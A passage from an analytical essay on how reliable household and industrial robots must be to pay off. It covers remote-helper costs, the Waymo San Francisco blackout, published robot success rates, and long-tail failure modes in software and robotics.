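If each failure required only five minutes of help, the robot would break even at a failure rate of 30%. With the other costs included, the break-even rate drops to about 5%. Over half of the total cost of failures comes from an accident that follows only one failure in 1,000, so a manufacturer that counts failures without recording their consequences will probably set the wrong target for the failure rate.

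At 90% success, failures cost $9.67 per robot-hour and the robot loses money. At 99%, they cost $0.97, and the robot is worth about $4 an hour more than it costs. Raising success to 99.9% saves another $0.87 an hour, and going from there to 99.99% saves less than $0.09 more. The break-even point would be 99.9% only if an average failure cost about $500, which is far too much for a dropped sock but plausible for a robot that handles medicines or expensive equipment.

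This calculation leaves out the owner's patience. A robot with a 5% failure rate would break even while failing five times a day, but few families would keep it. If the owner's time is also worth $20 an hour, the 17 minutes of daily checking would add $0.56 per robot-hour. A third nine that made checking unnecessary would therefore be worth $1.43 an hour instead of $0.87. For ordinary housework, customers are likely to demand more nines than repair costs alone would justify.

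### What a remote helper changes

A manufacturer can sell a robot before it is reliable enough to work alone if a person can step in remotely when it fails. If each failure takes five minutes of a helper's time at $20 an hour, it costs about $1.67 in labor.

| Task success | Help per robot-hour | Help for the fleet per day | Helpers busy on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $1.67 | $167,000 | 833 |
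| 99% | $0.17 | $16,700 | 83 |
| 99.9% | $0.017 | $1,670 | 8 |
| 99.99% | $0.0017 | $167 | 1 |

Each additional nine of reliability saves a tenth as much as the one before. The second nine saves the fleet $150,000 a day, which would pay for a large engineering department. The fourth saves $1,500 a day, or about $550,000 a year, enough for a few engineers. If help were the only cost of failure, a manufacturer would have little reason to go far beyond three nines.

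Support costs more than the helpers' hourly wage. Brooks's company Robust.AI has deployed 100 warehouse robots, and he told Heater, in *Rodney Brooks on the Realities of Deploying Robots*, that a fleet of this size needs a team ready day and night. The company had received only one emergency call in the middle of the night, but someone has to be available to answer such calls. Keeping one $20-an-hour helper on duty around the clock costs $3,360 a week. For 100 robots that each work 70 hours a week, this is $0.48 per robot-hour, about 28 times the cost of help at 99.9% in the table. With a fleet of 10,000, the same weekly cost could be a hundredth as much per robot. Brooks also expects to hire people closer to the robots, so that nobody has to fly across the country for a repair.

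### When the calls arrive together

At 99.9% success, the household fleet keeps an average of 8.3 helpers busy. If failures arrive independently and at random, the standard queueing formula for call centres gives an average wait for help of almost six minutes with nine helpers on duty, and about 14 seconds with 12. Having 12 on duty raises the cost of help from $0.017 to $0.024 per robot-hour, which is still very little.

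A few spare helpers are not enough when many failures have the same cause, such as a faulty software update. If 500 robots called for help at once, 12 helpers would need about three and a half hours to help them all.

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote helper for confirmation before they cross. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests came in at once that some answers were late and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

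More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes during the blackout, according to the county transportation authority's report on a public hearing about it, *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* (SFCTA, 2026). People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure".

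Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its service was new. After the blackout, it began sending its cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. This is probably cheaper than hiring enough helpers for the worst day of the year, who would have little to do on other days, but it also removes a human check.

A household robot that stalls in a power cut would cause less trouble than a stalled robotaxi, because it blocks one hallway instead of a street. But dozens of robots in the same hospital corridors could block each other. A commentary by Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, pointed out that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others. Helpers who deal with each machine separately may then fail to free any of them, because they have to move the machines in the right order.

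### How robotaxi companies use helpers

Robotaxis are the best-documented case of remote help for robots in public, although the companies keep many details secret. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 helpers on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars. The company also reported more than 400,000 rides a week. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, so each ride used at most about 1.8 minutes of a helper's time on average, including time spent waiting for requests.

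If each failure took five minutes of a helper's time, one person helping 43 household robots would be fully occupied when the robots succeeded at about 97% of their tasks. The comparison with Waymo is rough, because a Waymo helper usually answers a question within seconds and the car does the driving. Guiding a robot's hands through the rest of a half-finished dishwasher task takes much longer.

Other companies described their methods in letters to US Senator Edward Markey, who asked seven of them about remote assistance in February 2026 and whose office published the replies. Interiano (2026) explained in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that an Aurora truck is designed to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if no helper answers. Zoox makes fewer robotaxis available when its helpers are overloaded. A fleet of household robots could similarly delay laundry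 until fewer robots are waiting for help. Most of the companies let helpers give only advice, but Tesla's helpers can drive a car directly, at up to 10 miles per hour, as a last resort.

Helpers can also reduce future calls, because their decisions become training data. Motional wrote to Markey that about 90% of its remote sessions in 2022 dealt with unusual stationary obstacles, such as something blocking a lane. After the company improved its cars' lane changes, the share fell to about 6%. Motional did not give the total number of sessions, so the workload may have fallen much less than the share did.

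None of the seven companies disclosed how often its helpers step in, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't calculate how often a robotaxi succeeds without help.

### Helpers in the home

1X sells human help as a feature of NEO. In Expert Mode, an employee in the United States wears a virtual reality headset and steers the robot through a task it can't yet do. In an early press test, a person steered NEO the whole time, but the hardware was still slow and unsteady. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reports that the robot took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and almost fell while closing a dishwasher.

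Owners book these sessions in advance, so the cost estimate for five-minute rescues doesn't apply. A helper who steers the robot for an hour costs $20 per robot-hour, 12 times as much as rescuing a robot that succeeds 90% of the time. The monthly rent of $499 would pay for only 25 hours of such help, even if the robot cost nothing. 1X therefore needs NEO to do most of its work alone, but OODA Loop (2026) reports that the company has not said which functions will be fully autonomous.

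The Robot Report has suggested that 1X should make remote work NEO's main purpose, with people cleaning homes from miles away. At equal wages, this would usually cost more than hiring a cleaner, because people work more slowly through a robot and the robot itself costs money. It could still make sense where remote operators earn much less than local cleaners, or where few cleaners are available.

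Tau Robotics has started a cleaning service in San Francisco. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* reports that the pilot is open to 1,000 households at $30 an hour, and that each robot costs $50,000 to make. Human technicians supervise the robots through headsets and still make many of the decisions, such as where to vacuum. Tau's chief executive, Alexander Koch, hopes to phase out the technicians around 2028 or 2029.

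Tau has not published how many robots each technician supervises, but the number affects how long a robot takes to recover its manufacturing cost. If a technician paid $20 an hour supervised one robot, $10 of the robot's hourly price would remain, and it would need 5,000 paid hours to recover that cost. If the technician supervised four robots, $25 an hour would remain per robot, and 2,000 hours would be enough. These estimates leave out transport, repairs and office costs.

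Remote help also lets a stranger look into the home. NEO's owner must approve the helper's access by voice or phone, and 1X promises to blur people in the picture and let owners mark rooms as off limits. SMARTmania notes that blurring a face doesn't hide the letters on a table, and that a robot can't clean a bathroom it may not enter. Privacy protections can therefore make the robot less useful. If it gets stuck while the family is out, even a helper who is free at once may have to wait for the owner to answer the phone.

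### Harm that happens before anyone can help

Some failures happen too quickly for a remote helper to prevent. A glass that slips off a 90-centimetre counter hits the floor in about 0.43 seconds. Waymo reports a typical delay of about 150 milliseconds each way between its cars and helpers in the United States, and 250 milliseconds for helpers abroad. With similar delays, sending a warning picture to a helper and a command back to the robot would take 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, plus the helper's reaction time.

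Helpers also make mistakes. Markey's office cites a National Transportation Safety Board investigation that found a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a helper gave the car incorrect information. All seven companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice.

A remote technician, like an emergency stop, can only be a backup to the robot's automatic protective stop. At Tau, technicians watch for people who come too close to the robot and can make it lie down if something goes wrong. Ken Goldberg, a robotics professor at Berkeley, warned CBS News that a humanoid may fall over, thrash as it tries to get up, and hit somebody nearby. Even an arm moving at only 250 mm per second travels 125 mm in half a second, enough to reach a nearby child's hand.

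## How reliable are general-purpose robots now?

With the costs assumed above, the household robot breaks even at about 95% task success. In 2026, the Californian company Figure tested a humanoid on whole chores in 30 unfamiliar homes, and it completed 56% of the chores. Robots that repeat one job in one place often succeed around 99% of the time. Almost all of these success rates were reported by the companies that built the robots.

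### Chores in 30 unfamiliar homes

Figure rented the homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and published its results on 17 September. The robot had three chores. Park (2026), in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, lists what counted as success:

- In the living room, the robot had to put all 13 to 15 scattered toys into a basket.
- It had to fold four towels and put all of them into a basket.
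- On the bed, it had to place two pillows and both corners of the duvet at the head end and spread the duvet out.

A partly finished chore counted as a failure, as did any attempt that a person had to stop for safety. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) gives the time limits as one minute per toy, three minutes per towel, and one minute for each pillow and each side of the duvet. These rules are close to the strict definition of task failure used here, and much stricter than those of the grocery store study.

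Figure trained the robot's learned controller, Helix 2.5, in two stages. The first, called pretraining, used Index, Figure's collection of videos of people doing everyday things. According to Леви's *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, more than 86,000 people a week contribute to Index with a phone app or wearable cameras, and it grows by about 35 minutes of video every second. In the second stage, Figure trained a separate version of the controller for each chore, using data that included none of the test homes, toys, towels or bedding.

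To find out how much the videos helped, Figure also trained controllers of the same design on the same chore data but without Index.

| Chore | With pretraining | Without pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Making the bed | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
| Folding four towels | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Collecting the toys | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| All three | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

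Figure's headline result is a rise in success rate from 9% to 56%, although its own counts give 8.3% for the first number. Success rose more than sixfold, but the failure rate fell only by about half, from 92% to 44%, which is a gain of about a third of a nine.

The toys had the lowest success rate, probably because there were so many of them. If each of 14 toys had the same independent chance of reaching the basket, a 40% success rate for the room would imply about 94% per toy. The same calculation gives only 89% per towel. To tidy 99% of rooms completely, the robot would have to succeed with 99.93% of toys, missing only about one in 1,400.

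Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* points out that the test's figures are Figure's own and have had no independent peer review. Figure's chief executive, Adcock (2026), posted four hours of video from the homes, but the pretrained robot's 420 attempts would have taken about 35 hours if it used half the permitted time on average. A reporter for the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 thought the places in the video still looked like 30 well-lit show homes (*Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化*, 2026).

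The robot also had only three chores to do, each with a separately trained controller. According to Genbeta's *Brett Adcock, CEO de Figure AI y joven gurú de la IA*, 56% doesn't mean the robot can do more than half of all housework. Nobody has published a comparable figure for the mix of 100 daily tasks assumed for the household fleet.

### How much progress is 56%?

Two competitors publicly criticised the result, which 极客公园 describes as unusual in robotics. Nikolai Ensslen, co-founder of the motion control company Synapticon, argued that a robot generalises only if it works in a new place every time. By that standard, he said, Figure's numbers prove that controllers trained by imitation can't generalise. But a robot that succeeded at 99% of chores in every home would also fail his test. The comparison with the controllers that had no pretraining shows that much of what Helix 2.5 learned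 from the videos carried over to new homes.

Tony Zhao's objection is harder to answer. Zhao, co-founder of Sunday Robotics, wrote that useful work takes both generalisation and reliability. If the household robot failed at 44% of its 100 daily tasks, and each failure took five minutes of help, its owner would spend about 3 hours and 40 minutes a day helping it, which is more than the 3 hours and 20 minutes of work it saves.

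Zhao's company, Sunday, is also selling a household robot. In the company's own test, its ACT-2 controller folded 778 of 785 garments without help, or 99.1%. Each attempt involved one garment, while Figure's robot had to fold four towels and put them all into a basket. At 99.1% per garment, Sunday's robot would fold four in a row about 96% of the time, still far above Figure's 62%. The number of items therefore explains little of the gap. The rest could come from a better controller or from differences in the fabrics, robots or rooms.

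Figure is responding by collecting more data. It trained four controllers on increasing amounts of Index, up to eight times the smallest amount, and measured how well each predicted the robot's next movement. The error fell steadily with every doubling. Figure used the smaller runs to forecast the error of the largest one and missed by 0.54% of the total change. More video will therefore probably improve the predictions further. But Figure can't infer from this how many more beds the robot will make, because a controller can predict most movements almost perfectly and still lose its grip on the duvet. Market Business News notes that Figure itself says general humanoid robotics has not been solved.

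Avoiding the need for training data from each home may matter more to a manufacturer than the success rate, because a company that had to collect data in every customer's kitchen could hardly sell 10,000 robots. Figure's earlier controller, Helix 02, learned from data collected in the place where the robot would later work. According to Infobae, Figure says Helix 2.5 matched Helix 02's success rate on the same task with half as much data and none from the test homes.

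Other developers have also found that varied training data helps. Physical Intelligence, a company in San Francisco, trained versions of its π0.5 controller without certain kinds of data and tested them in conditions similar to their training. The version trained on all the data failed 17% of the time. Removing data from robots placed in many other homes raised the failure rate to 43%, while removing data from the web raised it only to 18% in this test.

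### Chores in simulation

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* tracks two robot benchmarks, RLBench and BEHAVIOR-1K. According to eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, the best method averaged 89.4% on RLBench by early 2026. On BEHAVIOR-1K, built around 1,000 realistic household activities, the top team fully completed only 12.4%.

eWeek presents this as the difference between the laboratory and the living room. But BEHAVIOR-1K is a simulation as well, so its 88% failure rate did not come from robots in real homes. The two benchmarks differ mainly in what they ask for. A typical RLBench task is short, such as opening a drawer with an arm fixed to a table. In BEHAVIOR-1K, the robot has to move through a house and finish a chore with many steps.

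Small failure rates add up over those steps. If each step succeeded 89.4% of the time, a 19-step chore would succeed about 12% of the time. This is only an illustration, since the two benchmarks have different steps, but it shows that the two scores could reflect similar levels of skill.

Figure's robot did better in real homes than the best BEHAVIOR-1K team did in simulated ones, but the two tests differed. Figure chose three chores and trained a controller for each. BEHAVIOR-1K covers many more activities, and its designers, rather than the teams that built the controllers, chose them.

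### One job, many times

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey for the research institute Epoch AI, includes results for narrower work. In one case, DYNA Robotics ran a robot for 24 hours without human intervention, and it folded more than 850 napkins with a success rate of 99.4%. At that rate, about five napkins failed, but the robot could go on to the next one. A robot can run unattended for a long time despite failures, as long as they don't block its work.

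DYNA's robots then folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed the quality check. This is the most useful record in the survey because it comes from paid work and covers far more attempts than any test described here. If every towel was checked, about 2,000 were rejected. The pass rate does not show how often someone had to intervene, such as by freeing a jammed towel or restarting the robot.

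Figure showed its humanoid sorting packages for an hour in an unedited video, with a claimed accuracy of 95%. The robot handled cardboard boxes quickly and plastic packages more gently, and turned them so a scanner could read the barcodes. It was about four times slower than an average worker. Figure's *Scaling Helix* describes two changes that helped the controller recover. One gave the controller a short record of where the robot's hands, torso and head had been, so it kept track of its work even when it revised the robot's movements more often. The other gave it a basic sense of touch by feeding back the forces on the robot, so the robot could correct its grip during a movement if a package slipped.

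A later controller, Helix 02, ran a logistics operation autonomously for 200 hours, according to Infobae. That is eight times as long as DYNA's napkin run, but it measures endurance. The run can't be placed on the scale of nines without the number of packages Helix 02 handled wrongly.

The published figures for the best-known factory trial of a humanoid also show output rather than a success rate. Figure 02 worked at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, for ten months in 2025 and helped build more than 30,000 cars. Its total of over 90,000 parts, about three per car, doesn't include those it dropped or misplaced. It operated for 1,250 hours, or roughly 29 a week, which is less than one full-time job. Market Business News reports that BMW added safety barriers and partitions and improved the plant's 5G coverage.

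BMW was satisfied enough to continue. In June 2026 it announced a project at the same plant with the newer Figure 03, according to Genbeta. The robot is meant to pick up components that arrive in no particular order and place them in carts in the sequence needed for assembly. This will be a harder test, because the robot can't rely on finding each part in the same position.

The Chinese battery maker CATL claims 99% reliability at human speed for humanoids that plug connectors into battery packs. The cables bend and twist, which makes them hard for a robot to handle, but the job and the workplace stay the same.

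The highest estimate in the survey is for warehouse robots that pick up products or unload boxes. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that these robots succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%, but the evidence for this estimate is among the weakest because it comes from interviews. Amazon's Vulcan, one of these robots, handles thousands of kinds of products, but it works in an area without people and calls for help when it can't handle an item. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads boxes by itself only after an employee has brought it to the right place.

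### How a robot learns from its own failures

Most learned controllers start by imitating people. Skilled people make few mistakes, so they rarely demonstrate how to recover from one. A small error can therefore put the robot in a position that never occurred in its training, where its next movement is more likely to be wrong too.

Reinforcement learning adds the robot's own attempts to its training. *Physical AI* describes it as a way to improve a controller through the outcomes of its actions. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence published a method of this kind called Recap, which also uses corrections from people. In simplified form, it works like this:

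1. People steer the robot through a task many times, and the controller learns to imitate them.
2. The robot tries the task by itself while a person watches. If it gets into trouble, the person takes over and steers it out. The system records every attempt and whether it succeeded.
3. A second network learns from the recordings to estimate how far the robot is from finishing. An approaching failure counts as being very far away.
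4. Software labels each movement as good if it brought the robot closer to finishing than expected, and as bad otherwise. Corrections by a person always count as good.
5. The controller trains again on all the recordings, with the labels as an additional input. When the robot works, the controller always receives the label "good".
6. The robot goes back to the task with the new controller, and the process repeats.

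The second network helps because a failure's cause often comes well before the failure. Suppose a robot making espresso grips the filter holder at a bad angle and can't fit it into the machine ten seconds later. If the software recorded only that the attempt failed, the controller could not learn which of its movements to change. With a good estimate of progress, the software can label the grip as the mistake.

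On some of the hardest tasks, Recap roughly halved the failure rate and more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour. Physical Intelligence also reported that one robot made espresso for 13 hours and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. These runs are much longer than the 137 seconds between interventions that *Habilis-β* reported for its humanoid, although the jobs were different. But halving the failure rate adds only 0.3 nines, so a robot that succeeds 90% of the time would need more than three halvings to reach 99%.

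Reinforcement learning can achieve more on a single, short task. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained robots on jobs such as fitting a memory module into a computer's circuit board. A person could correct the robot during practice, and a small network used camera images to classify each attempt as a success or failure. After one to two and a half hours of practice per task, the robots succeeded almost every time, on average about twice as often as controllers trained by imitation. But each controller had learned one task in one setup, so its success there is little evidence of how it would do with a different circuit board in another room.

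ByteDance's GR-RL, which also practises on a real robot, succeeds 83% of the time at threading shoelaces through eyelets, but takes about five times as long as a person. Small errors matter most in tasks like this, because a lace that is a few millimetres off misses the eyelet. Rivière and Denain found no demonstration of GR-RL lacing other shoes.

Practice on real robots also takes people's time. Someone has to watch the robot, correct it and often put the objects back for the next attempt. *Practice Is Not Free* found that the time this takes depends partly on the rule for when the robot calls a person.

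### Delivery, hospital and cleaning robots

Robots that mainly drive around have been in commercial use for longer. Rivière and Denain explain that moving around allows more error than handling things. A robot that crosses a room 10 cm to the left of its planned path usually still arrives, while a hand 10 cm off will miss the glass it is reaching for.

By February 2026, Uber Eats had been using wheeled robots to deliver meals in parts of Japan for nearly two years. Aethon's T3 robots carry supplies between the floors of hospitals at less than 3 km/h. At Narita Airport near Tokyo, autonomous wheelchairs made by WHILL take passengers between floors by lift, possibly along fixed routes. The survey has no success rates for any of these robots. It reports that wheeled delivery robots are reliable but occasionally get stuck, sometimes in the middle of the road.

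Rivière and Denain infer that robots carrying people or goods inside buildings are highly reliable, since these robots have stayed in service. This inference is weak because a robot can stay in service for months if people step in when it fails. In one of their own examples, Loki Robotics says that its cleaning robots have worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for more than six months, but also that many unusual situations required a person to steer the robot remotely.

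To judge a delivery or cleaning robot, a hospital would need to know how many trips the robot attempted and how often someone had to help. The STRANDS team published such records for its office and care-home robots ten years ago. For most commercial robots, outsiders still have to rely on general statements from the people who sell or run them.

### Success falls as the work varies

The table runs roughly from the most uniform work to the most varied, with the simulated tasks at the end. All entrants in the two benchmarks follow the same rules, and the warehouse figure comes from interviews. Developers reported all the other success rates themselves.

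| Work | What varies | One attempt | Success | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Napkins, 24-hour run (DYNA) | Very little | One napkin | 99.4% | 2.2 |
| Battery connectors (CATL) | Position of flexible cables | One connector | 99% | 2.0 |
| Car parts (Figure at BMW) | Little, in a prepared workplace | One part | No rate available | – |
| Towels for businesses (DYNA) | Ten clients, similar towels | One finished towel | 99% | 2.0 |
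| Warehouse picking and unloading | Many products, prepared workplace | One item | Over 99% | 2 to 3 |
| Package sorting (Figure) | Several types of package | One package | 95% | 1.3 |
| Garments (Sunday) | Garments | One garment | 99.1% | 2.0 |
| T-shirts and shorts (Physical Intelligence) | Simple garments | One garment | 95% | 1.3 |
| Jeans and other hard items (Physical Intelligence) | Thicker or more complex garments | One garment | 75% | 0.6 |
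| Precision tasks, such as using a key (Physical Intelligence) | A different skill for each task | One task | 52% | 0.3 |
| Whole chores (Figure) | 30 unfamiliar homes and new objects | 3 to 15 objects | 56% | 0.4 |
| RLBench, simulated | Short tasks | One task | 89.4% | 1.0 |
| BEHAVIOR-1K, simulated | Many kinds of household activity | One whole activity | 12.4% | 0.06 |

The trend is clear but uneven. Sunday's result is well above Physical Intelligence's for similar work. The attempts also differ greatly in length, and a robot that folds one napkin has fewer chances to fail than one that collects 14 toys.

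Towels allow a fairer comparison, because DYNA and Figure both tested nearly the same object. DYNA's robots failed the quality check on about 1% of towels in commercial use. Figure's humanoid failed on about 11% in unfamiliar homes, if its result for a four-towel task is converted to a rate per towel. That is roughly ten times DYNA's failure rate, or one nine less reliability. The difference can't all be attributed to the homes, because Figure's robot also had to stand, balance and put each towel into a basket.

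In Physical Intelligence's laundry results, the robot's failure rate rose from 5% on T-shirts and shorts to 25% on jeans and other difficult items. Its reliability fell by 0.7 nines even though the developer, room, furniture and chore stayed the same.

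## Why are the failures that remain mostly rare ones?

Engineers notice and fix common failures first, so the failures that remain are mostly rare. For example, if a robot folds T-shirts well but jeans badly, the obvious next step is to fix how it folds jeans. Because of this selection effect, a robot can improve quickly for a while and then seem to get stuck.

A failure mode is a distinct cause or pattern of failure that a single repair could remove. Suppose the household robots fail at 10% of their tasks. Ten common failure modes each spoil 0.9% of tasks, for a total of 9%. Another 10,000 modes each spoil one task in a million, which adds the last 1%.

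If engineers test ten robots for ten days, the robots attempt 10,000 tasks and fail about 1,000 times. Each of the ten common failure modes occurs about 90 times. The other 100 failures nearly all have different causes, and a busy team would probably classify them as miscellaneous. Repairing the ten common modes raises the success rate from 90% to 99%.

Every failure now comes from a rare mode. Each mode occurs about once in 27 years on a single robot and about once a day across the fleet. A robot's owner still sees one failure a day, but the 365 failures in a year have about 358 different causes. To gain the next nine of reliability, engineers would have to fix 9,000 modes, and each fix would prevent only about one of the fleet's 10,000 daily failures.

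Bishop and Bloomfield derive the selection effect for software faults in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*. In terms of tasks, a failure mode that spoils a fraction *f* of them has probability exp(−*ft*) of not appearing in *t* tasks. If engineers repair each mode the first time it appears, its expected contribution to the failure rate after *t* tasks is *f* · exp(−*ft*). Common modes contribute little because engineers have almost certainly found them, and the rarest contribute little because they hardly ever occur. The contribution is largest when *f* = 1/*t*, so after a million tasks, the modes that contribute most are those that occur about once in a million tasks.

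This assumes that engineers repair every fault immediately, but the fleet would meet about 6,300 of the 10,000 rare modes on its first day, far more than any team could repair. Diagnosis is also likely to be slow for a learned controller. According to Bishop and Bloomfield, if engineers must see a fault cause *d* failures before they can correct it, the worst-case failure rate is *d* times as high.

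### How quickly the frequencies fall

Because real failure modes don't fall neatly into two groups, a more general model ranks them from most to least frequent and describes how quickly frequency falls with rank. In a geometric pattern, each mode's frequency is a fixed fraction *r* of the previous one's, so the mode at rank *k* has frequency *f*₁ · *r*ᵏ⁻¹, where *f*₁ is the frequency of the most common mode. In a power law, the frequency at rank *k* is *f*₁ / *k*ᵃ, and a larger exponent *a* means a steeper fall.

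The table applies both patterns to a fleet that starts with a 10% failure rate, using *r* = 0.8 and *a* = 2.

| | Geometric | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent mode | 2% of tasks | 6.1% of tasks |
| 10th mode | 0.27% of tasks | 0.061% of tasks |
| 100th mode | One task in 200 billion | One task in 160,000 |
| Fleet failures after repair of the top 10 | 10,700 a day | 5,800 a day |
| Fleet failures after repair of the top 100 | One in about 130 years | 600 a day |

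After ten repairs, the power-law fleet fails less often than the geometric one. After 100, it still fails 600 times a day, while the geometric fleet almost never fails. Early progress is therefore a poor guide to how hard the later work will be. Each additional nine of reliability takes about the same number of repairs under the geometric pattern, but about ten times as many as the previous nine under this power law. Only the power law has a long tail, meaning many failure modes that are each very rare but together cause a substantial share of failures.

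There is evidence for both patterns. *Software reliability* describes an experiment in which researchers ran software repeatedly on independently generated inputs to estimate how often each error caused a failure. The rates varied widely, and the logarithm of the overall failure rate fell almost in a straight line as the researchers corrected errors, which is the geometric pattern. In *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, a text in NASA's archive of technical reports, most of the data instead show a brief period of many early failures, followed by a long period at a constant low rate. A long tail that repairs barely reduce would look like this, but so would random hardware breakdowns.

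### Faults in IBM's software

In 1984, Edward Adams published the best-known study of how often individual software faults cause trouble. He used IBM's service records, which, unusually, include how much customers used the software. IBM had this information because it charged by machine use (Jones, 2020, *What do we know about software reliability?*).

Adams sorted the faults by how long one machine would run, on average, before each fault caused a problem. The table gives approximate figures for one of the nine products he studied, and the results for the others were similar. The last column follows from the other two.

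| Average running time per problem | Share of faults | Share of problems |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 34% | 0.7% |
| 1,600 years | 29% | 1.7% |
| 500 years | 18% | 3.4% |
| 160 years | 10% | 6% |
| 50 years | 5% | 10% |
| 16 years | 2.1% | 13% |
| 5 years | 1.2% | 23% |
| 1.6 years | 0.7% | 42% |

Adams estimated the figures for the rarest faults, including the 5,000-year figure, by fitting a statistical model to the problems that many customers had while running the same software.

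Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, summarise his finding by saying that a small proportion of the hidden faults cause most failures in use. In the table, the faults in the last two rows are about 2% of the total and cause about two thirds of the problems. The third of faults in the top row cause less than 1% of the problems.

The faults in each row are about three times as rare as those in the row below. Most rows contain between one and a half and two and a half times as many faults as the row below. Under the geometric pattern, every row would contain about the same number, so IBM's software had a longer tail of rare faults than that pattern predicts. The rows nearer the top still caused fewer problems, because the faults became rarer faster than they became more numerous. Repairing the four most frequent groups, or 9% of all faults, would have prevented about 88% of problems.

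Adams concluded that customers gained most by installing fixes for the few frequent faults, which turned up early. Once a program had seen hundreds of months of use, it was usually better to wait to install a fix until the fault caused trouble, because a fix could introduce a new fault.

Ladkin (2005) says the best statistical testing can detect only faults that cause a failure at least once in 100,000 operating hours. A fault that causes one failure in 5,000 operating years is more than 400 times too rare to detect this way. The household fleet would still have such a failure about every 15 months.

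The number of faults that engineers have repaired is a poor guide to how many are left. Fenton and Neil report a study of two releases of a large commercial system, in which almost all the faults found before release were in modules that later caused almost no trouble. They suggest that testers may have worked harder on those modules. A robotics company with a long list of repaired kitchen failures may likewise have tested its robots thoroughly in kitchens and hardly at all in children's bedrooms.

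Adams's software ran on computers in data centres, so his percentages don't transfer to robots. But robots probably have a similarly wide spread of failure frequencies, because they contain plenty of ordinary software and must also deal with a physical world that varies much more than a computer's input.

### Surprises on the road

Self-driving cars are closer to household robots because they too must handle whatever they meet. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, imagines a car that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles and considers two possible reasons for that rate.

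- There are 100 kinds of surprise, and the car meets each kind once in 100 million miles. In a billion miles of testing, it meets every kind about ten times. With luck, engineers fix them all.
- There are 100,000 kinds, and the car meets each once in 100 billion miles. The same test reveals about 1% of them. After engineers have fixed those, the car goes 1.01 million miles between surprises instead of one million.

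The car has about 1,000 surprises during the test in either case. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman warned that a heavy tail could defeat the simple routine of driving until something fails and then fixing it. (A heavy tail is another name for a long one.)

Engineers can tell the two cases apart by checking whether failures repeat. They can estimate the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of failures, a method I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's. In the first case, nearly every kind has appeared several times, so the estimate is close to zero. In the second, about 990 of the 1,000 failures were of a kind seen only once, so the estimate is about 99%.

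The answer also depends on the size of the fleet. A single household robot would almost never encounter a one-in-a-million failure mode twice, but the fleet would encounter each one about ten times in ten days. Koopman's second case would apply to the fleet only for far rarer modes. A large fleet can find one-in-a-million modes within days, but repairing 9,000 of them is difficult. The forum essay *What’s Hard About Long Tails?* claims that fixing problems as they appear cannot deal with a long tail at all, which is too strong for a large fleet.

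Koopman's two cases are a thought experiment, and he put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" in his slides. He is more definite in a later essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. He argues that companies have learned, after investing tens of billions of dollars, that there are too many edge cases to catch them all, and have turned to remote helpers instead. But the use of helpers is weak evidence for a long tail, because Waymo's cars called them during the San Francisco blackout partly to confirm decisions that the software could often have made alone.

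His definition of an edge case also makes the argument harder to test. He counts anything under-represented in the training data, even if it is common in the world. By that definition, every mistake a car makes without an equipment defect involves an edge case. A company could meet many edge cases and still have mostly common failures.

Brooks blames rare situations for the slow spread of self-driving cars. In an interview that FlowingData quotes, he recalls that an autonomous vehicle drove around Paris in 1990 and says that people "underestimate the long tail of the natural environment". The history fits his explanation, but sensors, computers and laws also had to change before anyone could run a robotaxi service.

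### What robots get wrong in the field

Failure records for robots are scarcer, and most come from machines that still failed often. *How UGVs Physically Fail in the Field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) combined ten studies of 15 models of ground robot used by soldiers and rescue teams. The robots typically ran for only 6 to 20 hours between failures. In one study, half the failures came from the parts that move the robot or act on its surroundings, while in another 54% came from the control system. One robot trial recorded 35 failures in 32 days.

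The STRANDS robots also had a few dominant problems, such as blocked paths and carpets. So did the grocery store robot of Bajracharya and colleagues. The team's first robot completed 21.4% of its runs by the third field test. They then switched to a new machine, and reliability dropped before recovering to 35.7% in the sixth test. Between the last two tests, they concentrated on joint control errors and collisions with the surroundings. The share of listed items that the robot retrieved rose from 8.9% to 28.9%, which would have been unlikely if every failure had had its own rare cause.

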